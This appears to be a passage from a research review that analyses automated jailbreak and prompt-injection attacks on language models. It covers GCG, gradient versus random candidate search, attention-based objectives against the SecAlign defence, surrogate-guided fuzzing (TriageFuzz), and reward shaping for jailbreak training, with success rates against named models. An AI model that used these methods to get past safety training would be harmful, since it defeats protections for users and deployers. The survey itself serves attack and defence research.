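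Near the refusal boundary, $d'$ fell to between 0.5 and 2.1, a drop that Gondil puts at 40% to 75%. An unbiased predictor with a $d'$ of 0.5 would correctly predict about 60% of refusals and wrongly predict refusal for about 40% of the requests it answers. In the clear groups, $d'$ was 1.5 to 2.8, lower than most models' overall $d'$. The overall figures are higher because they mix plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests, which are easy to tell apart.

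Attackers work near this boundary, looking for a change that turns a refusal into an answer. They don't need a jailbreak for requests the model always answers, and no edit has yet worked on requests it refuses in every wording tried. The prompts of most interest to them are therefore the ones on which models predict their own behavior least accurately, so the 95.7% for Sonnet 4.5 is the wrong figure for judging the risk.

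The figures near the boundary are also less impressive than they look. Each request had three wordings, and the model refused one or two of the three for almost every request in the boundary groups. Always predicting the model's usual response to each request would therefore be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about that well, and the Claude models did somewhat better. The models predicted fairly well how they usually treat a request, but were much worse at predicting which wording would be the exception.

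These results should be treated with some caution because the boundary groups were small, from 18 requests for Llama to 75 for GPT-5.2. Some of the variation between wordings must also be chance, which self-knowledge could not predict. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8% if partial refusals no longer count as refusals.

Even accurate predictions of refusal would save an attacker few queries. Asking a model whether it will refuse a request takes one query, and so does sending the request and seeing whether it refuses. Asking first would help only if one question could cover many candidate wordings, or if such questions were less likely than the requests themselves to get the attacker's account banned.

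### Writing the edit that changes the answer

In the cost model, a sensitivity map raises only $p$, the chance of editing the right place. A model that could write the whole edit would also raise $s$, the chance that the edit works. Researchers call an edit that a model writes to change its own answer a self-generated counterfactual explanation. Such an edit is closer to what an attacker needs than a list of important words, but two studies from 2025 suggest that models are not very good at writing them.

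Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a text to classify or a problem to solve, then asked it to revise the input so that it would give a different, specified answer. An edit was valid if the model gave that answer when shown the revised input on its own. Validity ranged from 42% to 99% on the sentiment of film reviews, but from 0% to 13% on school maths problems. In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had to revise a problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

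The researchers also tried a version in which the model first names the parts of the input responsible for its answer and then changes only those. Comparing the two versions roughly tests whether self-reported importance helps. By the published figures, validity fell in 30 of the 42 pairings of model and dataset, and the average on film reviews dropped from 87% to 74%. The comparison isn't clean, because the instruction also restricts how much the model may change, and the valid edits to film reviews did become smaller on average. Still, the restriction would probably have done less harm if these models had known which words their answers depended on.

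A valid edit can also be useless. The easiest way to make a model call a negative film review positive is to write a positive review. The equivalent for a refused request is to turn it into a harmless one, which ends the refusal and gains the attacker nothing. So the size of the edit matters, and Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found a way to measure it. They used simple prediction tasks with two to four features, such as guessing from someone's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. By running the model on all of them, the researchers could find the smallest change that would really flip its prediction. They then calculated the excess distance of the model's own edit,

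$$d(z, z') - d(z, z^{*}),$$

where $z$ is the original input, $z'$ the model's edit, $z^{*}$ the nearest input that flips the prediction, and $d$ a distance that is 1 between opposite extremes of the dataset.

When Mayne and colleagues asked only for an edit that would flip the prediction, seven models produced valid edits 97% of the time on the income task. But the edits were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 produced valid edits every time on all three tasks, but their average excess distances were 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. When it had to raise a house price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of edits were the smallest possible.

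When the models were asked for the smallest edit, most of their edits on the income task were instead too small to change the prediction, so average validity fell to 36%. The share of edits that were exactly right rose to 14.9%, and no model got above 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways, and 91.4% of the failed edits by Llama 3.3 70B failed under every wording, so random variation doesn't explain these failures. Nor does trouble calculating distance, since o3 picked the closest of four candidates every time. A more likely cause is that the models were not trying to predict their own responses. The researchers found no attempt to do so in 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model, which often wrote as if another system were making the prediction. Telling the model to predict its own response to each candidate edit raised validity only from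 21% to 23%.

The income task has only two features, and anyone who knows roughly how age and education relate to pay could propose edits that often work. The 36% success rate is therefore less alarming than it may sound next to the invented example, in which an edit to a decisive token worked 5% of the time. The main results in both studies compare models and prompts with one another, not with an outsider's guesses, so they don't show how much of the success depends on self-knowledge. Small, valid edits should also be harder to find in natural language, which offers far more possible edits than a table with two to four features.

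### Jailbreak prompts and newer models

A brief search found no study that asks a model which words of a jailbreak prompt its response depends on and compares the answer with the results of ablation. The role experiment by Guo and colleagues is the nearest, but it asks about one given line and doesn't require the model to find the important words. Later work on self-generated edits has also used ordinary text. For example, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines whether the edits of ten open models are faithful, minimal and aimed at the evidence behind the decision, using sentiment analysis and a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

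Asking a model to report on how it handled a prompt means including that prompt in the request, which may set off the behaviour being studied. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes this problem in a baseline where researchers showed a model a jailbreak prompt and its own response, then asked what surprising thing it had been thinking about. Including the full response could make the model refuse to discuss it. When researchers replaced the response with a placeholder, the model sometimes answered the jailbreak instead of the question. The same problem could affect defenders who train a model to recognise its own compromised outputs.

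Self-reports are also harder to use in prompt injection, because the attacker usually can't see the whole prompt and so can't ask the target model about it. The attacker can ask about a guessed prompt instead, but the answer may not hold for the real one.

It is hard to predict how the strongest current models would do. The newest commercial models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both have successors. Gondil found a small improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 in predicting refusals, while Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success at finding small edits. They suspect that ordinary training does little to reward models for learning how they would behave in a separate conversation. If so, models' knowledge of their own sensitivity may depend more on whether developers train for it than on general progress in ability.

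## Experiments on gradient-guided attacks

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate gradients to find out what the model's output depends on, without having to ask the model. Automated attacks have used gradients for years. More recently, several groups have tested how much the gradients contribute by replacing them with random choices and keeping the rest of the attack the same. In most of these tests, the gradients made little difference.

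### How the search works

The attacker adds a block of tokens to a prompt, often 20 of them, and improves the block by changing one token at a time. Measuring improvement requires a number, so the attacker picks a target, which is some text that the model would produce if the attack were working. For a jailbreak this is usually an opening phrase that agrees to the request. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

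A target with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9, and one with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

A block of 20 tokens allows about two million single-token swaps. Scoring the swaps at just one position exactly would take a run of the model for every token in the vocabulary. *CamoDocs* (2026), a study of attacks that plant documents for a model to retrieve, rules this out as prohibitively expensive and uses the gradient as a shortcut. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token now at position $i$, $e_v$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss at $e_i$. Then

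$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) \approx \mathcal{L}(e_i) + g_i^{T}(e_v - e_i).$$

One backward pass gives the gradients at all 20 positions. After that, each of the two million estimates takes only a little arithmetic and no further run of the model.

The attack uses these estimates to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist to get the exact loss for each swap, keeps the best one and repeats from there. A bad estimate therefore wastes a run but does no other harm. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the position of each swap is random and the gradient determines only which replacements are shortlisted. In the cost model, the gradient is meant to raise $s$, the chance that an edit works, rather than $p$.

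In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) credit the linear estimate to a 2018 paper by Ebrahimi and colleagues, which introduced HotFlip, a white-box attack on text classifiers. In 2020, Shin and colleagues introduced AutoPrompt, which automatically generated prompts to draw out what language models know. Zou and colleagues built on AutoPrompt to develop Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which they introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). At the time, jailbreaks took a lot of human ingenuity, and attempts to automate them had met with limited success. GCG automated the search, aiming to find a single suffix that would work on many different requests.

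*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual GCG configuration as 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 exact evaluations per goal. At a hypothetical price of 1 cent per query, that would cost $2,560 on a commercial service, not counting lost accounts. Attackers therefore run GCG on models whose weights they have.

### Why the estimate can mislead

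The gradient estimate is reliable only for small steps, and a token swap may be a large one. Suppose that moving a distance $t$ towards some replacement changes the loss by $-t + t^2$. The estimate includes only the first term, $-t$. At $t = 0.2$ the estimated drop is 0.2, close to the real drop of 0.16. At $t = 1.5$ the estimated drop is 1.5, but the loss rises by 0.75.

GCG's ranking of swaps adds to the problem because the predicted drop in loss grows with the length of the step. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a distant token can outrank one that lies closer to the direction of steepest descent, simply because the step is longer. Linear estimates are also least reliable for long steps. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that GCG's dependence on local gradient information may produce poor suffixes or unstable results.

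Even a good ranking might add little, because the attack tests so many candidates at each step. If 1% of all swaps lower the loss, 512 random swaps have a 99% chance of including at least one improvement. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 40%. So the value of the gradient depends partly on how rare good swaps are, which has to be measured by experiment.

### Random candidates in place of ranked ones

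The most careful test is in *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025). It used 50 examples of prompt injection, each with a user's instruction and accompanying data. The data ended with a harmless injected instruction to print a fixed word, followed by 20 adjustable tokens. Two searches adjusted these tokens, differing only in where their candidates came from. The guided search sampled from the 256 best-ranked replacements at each position, and the unguided search sampled from 256 random ones. Both started with the same random tokens, ran for 500 steps and computed exact scores for 512 candidates at each step.

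For each example they repeated the pair of searches up to five times from different starting points and averaged the difference in the best loss:

$$D_r = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{r}\Big(\min_k \mathcal{L}^{(g)}_{\alpha}(k) - \min_k \mathcal{L}^{(u)}_{\alpha}(k)\Big).$$

Here $r$ is the number of repetitions, $k$ is the step, and $g$ and $u$ stand for guided and unguided. A negative value means the guided attack did better. Across the 50 examples, the mean was 0.7 with one run each, then −0.1 and −0.2 as the number of runs increased. The average loss curves also stayed close together, so the guided attack did not reach a given loss noticeably sooner.

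Most of the difference on any one example came from luck, so the mean near zero is unlikely to be an average of examples where the gradient helps a lot and others where it hurts. The standard deviation of $D_r$ across examples fell from 8.4 to 2.5 as the number of runs rose to five, while chance alone would have reduced it to about 3.8.

The test can't exclude a modest benefit, however. With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error of the mean is about 0.35, so the true mean could plausibly be as low as −0.9, which would make the target about two and a half times as likely. Pandya and colleagues compared losses here, not success rates, and a lower loss doesn't always make a failed attack succeed.

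Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, repeated the comparison but measured how often attacks succeeded. They attacked AI agents that read emails and files and can act on a user's behalf, and counted an attack as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. On two groups of tasks with Qwen3-4B, random candidates succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-ranked ones about 25%. The rates for at least one success in four independent attempts were about 67% and 50%. Each group had only 20 pairs of user task and attacker's goal, so the lead for random candidates may well be chance. But this result would be surprising if the gradient helped a lot.

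In the main experiments by Hofer and colleagues, GCG clearly beat surrounding the injected instruction with fixed random tokens, so the optimisation did matter. Most of GCG's success therefore seems to come from scoring candidates exactly, and little of it from ranking them.

Both of these tests concern prompt injection. For jailbreaks, *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compared GCG with a search that makes random token swaps and keeps the best. With 20-token suffixes and about 250,000 evaluations each, the random search succeeded on 42% (±4 points) of goals against Llama-2-7B, and GCG on 45% (±5 points).

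### How well the gradient ranks swaps

Cardoso and colleagues measured the ranking directly, but in feature visualization rather than in an attack. Feature visualization means finding text that strongly activates one chosen feature inside a model, in this case Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For 50 features, they took the prompts that GCG had passed through in earlier runs, tried new swaps from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, and recorded which swaps raised the activation.

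The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the ranking of all 1,024. If the estimate were accurate, they would cluster at the top.

The gradient is still of some use despite this finding. Improvements were about equally common at all ranks, but the largest ones were more common at the top ranks, which accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. GCG keeps only the best candidate at each step, so an occasional large improvement helps it more than many small ones. The 1,024 tokens are also only about 1% of a vocabulary of 100,000. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among the better-ranked ones. The gradient seems useful for roughly filtering the whole vocabulary, but not for choosing among the tokens that pass.

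The ranking also had systematic errors. Some low-ranked tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, produced real improvements. An attack that tries only the top-ranked tokens would miss them.

Among the existing methods that Cardoso and colleagues tested, GCG did best on features in the early layers of the network, while a gradient-free method did best by a small margin in the last layers. A likely reason is that fewer calculations separate the input from an early feature, so a linear estimate is more accurate there. A refusal depends on the output of the whole network, so the results for late layers are probably the better guide to attacks.

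As in the experiment by Pandya and colleagues, the results depended heavily on chance. Runs that started from the same prompt ended with activations that typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation found in ordinary text. Comparing methods on one run each can therefore easily make a useless signal look helpful, or the reverse.

### Evidence in the gradient's favour

The best evidence that gradients help comes from Geisler and colleagues, who attacked Llama 3 8B with 50 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They varied how the attack proposed swaps and how it chose the best one. Proposing swaps at random consistently worked worst, so they concluded that the gradient is somewhat informative.

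| Study | Task | Evaluations per run | Gradient-ranked candidates | Random candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues | Prompt injection, printing a fixed word | 256,000 | Best loss about the same | Best loss about the same |
| Hofer and colleagues | Prompt injection, Qwen3-4B agent | 204,800 | About 25% success | About 33% success |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | Jailbreaks, Llama-2-7B | About 250,000 | 45% success | 42% success |
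| Geisler and colleagues | Jailbreaks, Llama 3 8B | 256,000 | Higher success | Lower success |

The type of attack can't fully explain the disagreement, because Nurlanov and colleagues also studied jailbreaks and found almost no difference. The choice of model might explain it. If safety training leaves fewer swaps that help, random candidates will include them less often and a rough filter will be more useful. Chance could also explain the disagreement. Geisler and colleagues ran one trial per request, and with 50 requests a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Random proposals did worst whichever way the attack chose the best candidate, but those comparisons used the same requests, so they are not independent.

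Xu and colleagues provide some indirect support. They ranked candidate tokens by direction first and distance second, and report that this raised success rates and reduced the number of steps. If the gradient were pure noise, using it more carefully shouldn't help. But the change probably also favours nearer tokens, which might help by itself. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with random candidates. Their overall result, 100% success on Llama-2-7B against 54% for GCG, also reflects a new loss function, and an earlier variant of GCG had already scored 100% on the same test.

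All four experiments in the table used at least 256 candidates at every step, and a ranking should matter least when the search is that wide. Geisler and colleagues suspect that the wide search explains why it made so little difference which objective supplied the gradient. An attacker limited to ten candidates per step would rely much more on the shortlist, and these experiments provide little evidence about that case.

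### Changing what the search aims for

Changing the objective had a larger effect than changing how the attack proposed swaps. In experiments by Geisler and colleagues, random proposals with a better objective beat standard GCG by a large margin.

The usual objective aims to make the model begin its answer with an agreeable opening, but the model can produce that opening and then decline to help. In one example from Geisler and colleagues, GCG made the opening more than 60% likely and the answer was still harmless. When they instead optimised for the harmfulness of the full answers, as scored by a judge model, the success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B.

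Nurlanov and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their random search succeeded 42% of the time when it optimised only for the opening. The full method changes the loss and checks a varied set of earlier candidates for real success before choosing one. It succeeded 78% of the time with a single final attempt. The checks cover 100 candidates, so they add little to a budget of 250,000 evaluations.

Pandya and colleagues improved on GCG with a method that requires access to the model's internals. They attacked models protected by SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any instructions in the data it reads. SecAlign had blocked almost all GCG attacks in its developers' tests. The new attack first maximises the attention the model pays to the injected instruction, rather than the probability of the target output, and gives more weight to the attention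 heads that most affect the output. It then uses the result as the starting point for ordinary GCG.

The table gives success rates on 40 examples. Both attacks used the same starting points, number of steps and number of evaluations per step.

| Adjustable tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, attention objective | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, attention objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
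| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

With 25 tokens on Llama-3-8B, the attention objective broke 23 of the 40 examples and GCG broke 13. That gap could be partly chance, but the attention objective did better in all eight comparisons. It also took about twice as long as GCG for the same number of evaluations, so its advantage would be smaller for an attacker with limited computing time. Increasing the number of tokens from 20 to 25 raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B by 20 percentage points, almost as much as the 25 points that the attention objective added at 25 tokens.

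The attention-based search still uses gradients to shortlist its swaps, but they are gradients of a different objective, so this result need not contradict the finding that gradients add nothing. Pandya and colleagues attribute that finding to the usual objective, the probability of a target, which they think changes too irregularly from token to token for its gradient to be a useful guide. Attention may change more smoothly. Or the attention objective may just be better at identifying which candidates to keep, in which case random candidates would work as well as those chosen by gradient. Running the attention objective with random candidates would distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

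One kind of sensitivity information did help here. Weighting the attention heads by how strongly the target's probability responds to them gave lower losses than weighting all heads equally or using only the first or last layer. But this is sensitivity to components inside the network, not to words in the prompt, so a sensitivity map does not contain it, and neither would a model's statement about which words affected its answer. An attacker who can calculate it already has the model's weights.

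### Attackers without the weights

Hofer and colleagues tested whether injections found with GCG for Qwen3-4B also worked on other models. They used only tasks on which the attack had worked at least some of the time. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time against larger models from the same family, but less than 2% of the time against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer versions of these closed models have since come out, but success rates fell so much outside the Qwen family that an attacker could not rely on transfer.

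Relying on gradients can make it harder to build attacks that transfer to other models. An attack that works on several open models at once is more likely to work on a closed one, but gradient methods usually require the open models to share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Random search doesn't require this. Nurlanov and colleagues used it against groups of open models with different tokenizers, and adding Llama 3 to the group raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, from 12.2% to 22.0%.

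If the gradient contributes so little, then open weights help an attacker mainly by making it possible to score hundreds of thousands of candidates exactly and in private, without risking an account. An attacker could do that without knowing which tokens matter. Other experiments address whether attribution scores from an open model are a better guide than its gradients.

### Predicting the gradient

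In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's sensitivity to its input with little compute. They fitted a linear formula that estimates the gradient from values the model already computes in a forward pass, so the attack no longer needs a backward pass.

In GCG, predicted gradients worked as well as exact ones. Success on one benchmark was 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact gradients for Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4% and 17.2% for Llama-2-7B. Where the attack worked at all, predicted gradients produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second as exact ones. This speedup probably depends on a short search. Each attack took seconds, so it must have used far fewer evaluations than GCG's usual 256,000. With 512 evaluations for every backward pass, skipping the backward pass would save very little time.

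The equal success rates could mean that the predictions were good, or that the quality of the ranking hardly matters. Ciosek and colleagues did not test this by running GCG with random candidates. Their random baseline adds random tokens without any search, and they say it is not a substitute for that test.

A second experiment in the same paper helps to decide between the two readings. The attacker changes the embeddings directly, which is impossible through a chat window but allows steps of any size. With ten small steps on Qwen2.5-3B, attacks using exact gradients succeeded 72.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for predicted gradients. Accurate gradients therefore helped a lot when the steps were small, but made no visible difference when each step swapped one token for another. The two attacks used separately trained predictors, so the comparison isn't exact, but this pattern is what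 we would expect if gradients fail for token swaps because they only describe the effect of small changes.

Training the predictor also took between 159 and 260 seconds for one of the embedding attacks on Qwen2.5-3B. The faster attack saved that much time only after 1,280 to 2,113 prompts. The predictor may need retraining for a new model or a different kind of prompt.

Accurate knowledge of sensitivity could still help attackers if it covered the changes they can make. The gradient is exact for tiny changes to the input, but attackers who type text can't make those, and it is often wrong about the swaps they can make. If a predictor could pick out the best of the two million possible swaps at each step, one run could replace 512, and the swap would usually be better than the best of a random 512. Training a predictor on real ablations, as Li and colleagues did with exam hints, avoids the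 gradient's limitation to tiny changes because the examples record the effects of actual changes to the text. But predicting the effect of removing one known hint is much easier than ranking two million swaps.

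## Experiments on attribution-guided jailbreak search

An attacker can also score the words of a prompt by importance and change the highest-scoring ones first. This method comes from attacks on text classifiers, where researchers have compared it with changing words in random order. Only a few studies have made the same comparison for jailbreaks.

### Ranking words to fool a classifier

An attacker of a text classifier starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly, such as a negative restaurant review, and replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes. To choose which words to replace first, the attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. The attacker then works through the words from the largest fall to the smallest, trying every permitted replacement for each word and keeping the one that lowers the probability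 most.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) measured what the ranking contributes by replacing it with a random order of words and keeping the rest of the attack the same. It tested 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and rules for permitted replacements. The table gives the results for BERT, a small language model from 2018, on Yelp reviews, with query counts averaged over successful attacks.

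| Rules for replacements | Random order | Ranked by deletion | Ranked by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 29.9% success, 61 queries | 33.7%, 189 queries | 33.2%, 55 queries |
| Intermediate | 53.9%, 118 queries | 54.3%, 238 queries | 53.7%, 94 queries |
| Loosest | 72.3%, 279 queries | 91.9%, 364 queries | 77.6%, 189 queries |

Ranking words by deletion raised the success rate in 14 of the 15 combinations, but it took more queries per successful attack in all 15. The deletions alone take one query per word, which adds up for long texts such as Yelp reviews. When Yoo and colleagues compared the methods at equal query budgets, random order did better at the smallest budgets and ranking by deletion did better at the rest.

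The gradient column is a better guide to how many queries an attacker might save with a self-report that takes no extra queries to obtain, because an attacker with the weights gets the gradient ranking without extra queries too. In the three combinations with BERT on Yelp reviews, the gradient ranking reduced the number of queries by 10%, 20% and 32%. In the other 12 combinations, the effect ranged from 17% more queries to 18% fewer. The comparison is slightly uneven because each method succeeded on a different set of texts, but none of these reductions is close to the sixfold reduction in the invented example.

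Ranking words by importance can raise the success rate even when queries are unlimited, probably because the rules limit how much the text may differ from the original. An attack that starts with unimportant words uses up this allowance on changes that have little effect. Under the loosest rules, attacks changed 7.5% of the words in a Yelp review when they took words in random order and 5.1% when they ranked them by deletion.

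In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) also dropped the rules, so that almost every attack succeeded. Ranking by deletion then took 147.5 queries on film reviews, compared with 172.8 for random order, and 85.3 on pairs of short sentences, compared with 85.9. Under strict rules, which leave little to search, ranking had added about 20 queries on both datasets, so the deletions probably used about that many. An attacker who already had the same ranking would therefore have needed about a quarter fewer queries than with random order.

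A different unguided search used far fewer queries. It tried one random replacement at a time, kept any that helped, and went through the text repeatedly until the label changed. On film reviews it succeeded 98.7% of the time with an average of 15.9 queries, about a ninth as many as the ranked attack. The ranked attack used most of its queries to test up to 50 replacements for each word, and knowing which word to start with does little to reduce that testing. The random search replaced more of the words, 37.5% compared with 16.4%. Berger and colleagues concluded that the standard test tasks were too easy to reveal much about search methods.

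All these attacks used the classifier's probabilities. *LimeAttack* (2023) describes an attack that uses only the label, which is closer to what an attacker has when a chatbot reveals only whether it refuses. Choosing words at random instead of by importance lowered the attack's success rate by 9% on one set of film reviews and 6% on another. Choosing them by importance reduced average queries from 157.2 to 153.3 on the first set and from 148.1 to 132.5 on the second.

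*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) raises the familiar objection that deleting a word changes the meaning of the text, so a ranking based on deletion may not show which words the classifier relied on.

Ranking words by importance could help more against a chatbot than against these classifiers, which changed their labels so easily that a ranking could save little searching. But the important words in a refused request may be the request itself, and those are harder to reword than "terrible" in a film review, which can become "dreadful" and leave the review negative.

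### Using a surrogate's map on a closed target

*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on jailbreaks. Its attack, TriageFuzz, adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many automatically varied inputs. TriageFuzz maps the prompt's sensitivity using the attention weights of an open surrogate model, Llama 3.1 8B. A second model, Vicuna-13B, then rewrites the highest-scoring phrases. The surrogate also estimates how strongly each complete prompt tends towards refusal, and the attack devotes more of its budget to the prompts with the lowest estimates. The target receives only the finished prompts, and the attacker sees only the target's answers.

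On Gemma-7B, TriageFuzz reached a 90% success rate with a budget of 18 queries per goal, while the best of the other automated attacks needed 62. Averaged over six open models with three to nine billion parameters, its success rate with 10 queries was 63.8%, compared with 42.7% for the best competitor. With 25 queries, it was 92.2%, compared with 63.6%. These budgets count only queries to the target, not the work done by the surrogate and the rewriting model.

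We can't attribute the whole difference between 18 and 62 queries to the map. The competing attacks also lack the surrogate's estimates for complete prompts and give their rewriting models different instructions, and either could account for part of the difference.

To test how much the map contributes, Chen and colleagues compared TriageFuzz with a version that chose the positions to rewrite at random. They ran both on three target models, at budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 queries. The guided version did better throughout, and they describe the gap as significant. They present the rates in a chart and give no figures in the text, so it is hard to judge how much of the 44-query saving comes from the map alone.

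Random positions are also a weak baseline, because the rewriting model could probably find the objectionable phrase in a harmful request without being told where it is. In TriageFuzz it already helps choose the phrases, since it turns the surrogate's scores for individual tokens into complete phrases and leaves out words such as "the". A fairer test would let the rewriting model choose the phrases without the scores. If that version took about as many queries as the guided one, the scores would have added nothing to what the model can find by reading the request.

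### Changing the surrogate or the rewriter

Chen and colleagues also repeated the attack with other surrogates and other rewriting models. The table averages their results over the six targets.

| Surrogate | Rewriting model | Success with 10 queries | Success with 25 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna-13B | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 90.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 90.5% |
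| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | 82.5% | 93.8% |

Changing the surrogate made almost no difference on average, though success rates on individual targets varied by 2 to 4 percentage points with 25 queries and by up to 10 points with 10 queries. Changing the rewriting model had a much larger effect. On Llama 3 8B with 10 queries, it moved the success rate from 42.5% to 77%. In the cost model, the rewriter affects whether an edit works ($s$), while the map affects only where the edit is made ($p$).

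A surrogate from the target's own family had no consistent advantage. With 10 queries against Llama 3 8B, the attack did worst with the map from Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the target (42.5%), and best with the map from Mistral-7B (52.5%). Against Qwen2.5-7B, the Qwen surrogate did best, but only by 2.5 points.

The three surrogates might do equally well because their maps agree, so any of them finds the phrases the target is sensitive to. Or the maps might disagree with little effect on the result, because the rewriting model corrects their mistakes. Comparing the maps token by token would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, replacing the surrogate's map with the target's own account of its sensitivity would probably save few queries in this attack.

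With 25 queries per goal against commercial models, TriageFuzz succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 84% on GPT-4o and 80.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best competing attack reached 74%, 61.5% and 28%. TriageFuzz's lead was largest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that best resisted the other attacks, as the cost model would predict if the map were responsible. But all three models date from 2024 or earlier. Timm and colleagues found that two much newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted every candidate they tried, though they did not test TriageFuzz.

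### Attention maps with the target's weights

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report figures for a similar comparison in *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks*. Their attack first has a model rephrase the harmful request, then makes small edits to the result. It uses the target model's attention weights to choose where to edit and classifiers trained on the target's internal values to choose which edits to keep, so the attacker needs white-box access. To test whether the attention weights help, they chose the edit positions at random and left the rest of the attack unchanged.

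| Target | Random positions | Positions from the map | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.5% | 76.0% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.5% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.0% | 72.5% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 89.0% | 1.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 74.5% | 76.0% | 1.5 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 |

The map raised the success rate by 2.9 points on average. With 200 requests per model, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but five favored the map and none went against it, so it probably helps a little. In another test by Wang and colleagues, the initial rephrasing accounted for most of the attack's success, and the small edits added less.

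This result may understate how much a good map could help. The scores average attention across the heads in the network's first layer, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the reliability of averaged attention varies a lot between models. The attack also makes only a few edits to a request that the first stage has already disguised, so the map has little to improve. The experiment compares success rates for a fixed number of edits, so it doesn't measure how many queries the map would save an attacker who stops at the first success.

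### Attention as a measure of progress

Sensitivity information can also help an attacker judge which of several failed prompts came closest to working. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They measured how much attention Qwen3-8B gave to harmful words during 100 jailbreak attempts, 42 of which had succeeded. In successful attempts, the model tended to give less attention to harmful words in the prompt and more to those in its reasoning. They turned this pattern into a score and trained a small network to choose prompt-rewriting strategies that raised the score.

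They then replaced the score with other training signals and kept the training method and the available strategies the same. The attack had at most five turns per goal, each with a new version of the prompt. The last column estimates the number of turns needed for one success, assuming every failed goal used all five.

| Training signal | Success rate | Average turns when successful | Estimated turns per success, including failures |
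|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 96% | 1.71 | 1.9 |
| Harmfulness score from a judge model | 88% | 2.45 | 3.1 |
| Success or failure only | 82% | 3.10 | 4.2 |
| No training, random strategies | 64% | 4.53 | 7.3 |

The attention score saved about 1.2 turns per success compared with a judge model that was given only the answers. This is better evidence that information from inside a model helps an attacker than the small gain from choosing positions by attention. Any judge can recognize a refusal, but the attention score also shows whether a refused prompt came close to working.

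The training took 6,000 turns and about 15 hours on one graphics processor. The attack needs 5.4 fewer turns per success than choosing strategies at random, which requires no training, so it would make up for the training turns after about 1,100 successes. An attacker running an open model might not mind the training turns, since they carry no risk of losing an account.

The attack uses a fixed list and a second language model, not the score, to find the harmful words in the text. The attention weights add only how strongly the target responds to those words in its prompt and in its own reasoning. A self-report that named the decisive words would therefore duplicate information the attack already has. To be useful here, it would have to measure how the words' influence changes from one version of a prompt to the next, which is harder than naming them.

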